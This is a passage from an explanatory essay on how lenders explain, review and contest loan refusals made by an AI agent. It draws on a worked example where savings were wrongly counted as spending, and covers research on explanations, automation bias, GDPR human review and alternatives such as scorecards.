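| Regulation B | Fails: omits the principal reason | Fails: does not identify the principal reasons | Meets it on reasons; the lender may owe separate credit report disclosures |
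| Administrative law, if a public body had decided | Fails: too vague to challenge | Fails: does not set out the grounds | Partly: the body would have to add the legal rule it applied |

Only the third letter is likely to reveal the savings mistake. The applicant would recognise the account number and could reply the same day. In the second letter, the mistake is hidden in "sorted 400 transactions into categories". An applicant who keeps a careful budget might notice that €310 is too low, but wouldn't know why.

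The lender's own tests would not have revealed the mistake either, because every run with the original income reused the second agent's stored figure.

### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

There is some evidence that people who challenge a decision need more than a stated reason. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%) when they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when they had none.

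This doesn't show that access caused the success, as Stewart acknowledges. There are only eleven cases, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The study also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so this definition may account for part of the link between access and success. Still, the result fits the loan example, where the applicant could do much more with the list of payments than with "disposable income".

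A fluent explanation can also make readers less critical. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral or persuasive style.

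The explanations did not make people's judgments more accurate. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction, and a further analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, in which turning SHAP scores into stories improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

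The participants in the 320-person experiment judged strangers, so the results apply more directly to a loan officer than to an applicant, who has a strong motive to look for mistakes. Neither Stewart nor Marusich and colleagues tested whether refused applicants could find an error in their own file. A lender could test this cheaply by giving volunteers invented bank statements and a letter with a known mistake, then counting how many find the mistake.

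### Human review after a complaint

If the applicant replies to the letter, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives them the right to have a person intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision, but not the right to a different result.

According to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, the reviewer needs the authority and access to the data that the EU guidelines require for human involvement to count, and should also consider anything new from the applicant. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also says people overseeing automated decisions should be able to act without fear of repercussions. An EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high.

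In the loan case, the reviewer needs to see the bank statements, the second agent's categories, the article, the test results and the applicant's reply. The reviewer must also be able to correct the €310 figure, disregard the article and approve the loan. Being able only to correct the figure and send the file back to the agent isn't enough, because the agent would probably refuse the loan again.

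Reviewers may still defer to the agent. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, and others had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used them. The screen showed how each characteristic counted, and the researchers had told participants that relying on the second model could lead them to discriminate. Participants were still equally likely to follow either model.

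Participants followed the model's advice in 55% of cases, according to an abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. That isn't high, since someone choosing at random would agree with the model about half the time. More worryingly, the warning and the on-screen explanations did not make people more sceptical of the discriminatory advice.

The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a loan officer can uphold a refusal with one click but must write a page of justification to reverse it, the lender should expect few reversals.

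*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output, and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, so an experienced loan officer may be less prone to this bias than online volunteers.

The lender can reduce the risk by having the reviewer calculate disposable income from the bank statements before seeing the agent's figure. A reviewer who got €410 would see that something was wrong.

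### When the lender cannot establish the reasons

Sometimes the lender can't honestly write the third letter. The log may be incomplete, the provider may have retired the model, or the refusal rate may stay the same whichever fact the lender tests. The CFPB has withdrawn the circulars in which it said a lender may not use a model whose reasons it can't identify, but the duty to give specific reasons still applies. A lender in this position has four main choices.

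A lender that can't explain a refusal can have a person decide again from the original documents, without seeing the agent's conclusion. That person can give their own reasons and answer questions about them. This mainly takes staff time. If the lender refuses 2,000 applications a month and each takes an officer 45 minutes, redoing them all would take 1,500 hours, or about ten full-time officers. Redoing only the tenth that it can't explain would take about one officer. People are also biased. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

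A second choice is to let the agent gather the facts while a published rule or a simple scorecard decides. With *I* as monthly income and *S* as monthly spending, the rule might be

approve if *I* − *S* ≥ €350; otherwise refuse.

The lender would then know exactly why the rule refused someone. A language model could still write the letter. When Arunkumar V gave three small models every reason the rule system had found, 95% of their explanations cited facts that could reverse the refusal.

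But the rule explains only its own step. If the agent still supplies *S* and still counts savings as spending, the rule will refuse the loan because €310 is below €350, and the lender will accurately explain a wrong refusal. The lender should therefore record where each input came from, and could ask applicants to confirm the figures before it applies the rule. This would delay decisions by a few days, but applicants know their bank accounts best and could catch the mistake. With the figure corrected to €410, the rule would approve the loan, whereas the agent usually still refused it.

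A rule also ignores relevant facts that nobody thought to include. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating, who can show a professor earlier drafts and handwritten notes. A model with a fixed list of inputs can't consider this evidence. People may also want a person to make the final decision. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for US food benefits, participants were comfortable with AI gathering objective criteria but preferred human caseworkers to determine eligibility.

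The lender could instead restrict the agent's sources. Without web search, the agent would never have found the article, and the lender would have fewer possible influences to test. But the agent would also miss true and relevant news about an applicant's job. The lender would still need to test how the agent weighs the remaining documents, because restricting sources doesn't reveal this and bank statements alone contain plenty that could influence the agent improperly.

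Finally, the lender could stop using the agent for these decisions, but service would be slower, and the lender would need more staff and lose any accuracy the agent had added. It could instead let the agent approve clear cases and send everyone else to a loan officer. Few approved applicants will ask for reasons, although *The explanation dialogues* points out that the information people are owed about an automated decision doesn't depend on its outcome. Officers might also start to treat a referral as a warning, and the agent's unexplained judgment would then influence their decisions.

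### Do these limits make decisions less accurate?

Restricting a loan agent could make its decisions less accurate. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from their banking model, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%, so its error rate nearly doubled. If the agent's accuracy fell by a similar amount, the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid and approve more who would not repay.

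That example is weaker than it looks. A lender can't expect to keep accuracy gained by counting an applicant's gender against them. The model predicted how 528 people behaved in an economic game, and the researchers warn that its performance may be overstated because they didn't check it on a separate group.

In other cases, a lender may lose no accuracy by using a simpler model. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a lender with several equally accurate models is free to choose the one that is easiest to interpret, though this helps only if one of them is simple. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites research that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. This suggests that simple models often work well for credit, but it doesn't show that they would be as accurate as an agent that reads bank statements and news articles.

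None of this work compares an agent with a scorecard on real loans. A lender that assumes its agent is more accurate should test this by running both on past applications and counting the mistakes. The comparison would be incomplete, because the lender only knows whether the people it approved repaid, but it would give some idea of how much the limits reduce accuracy.
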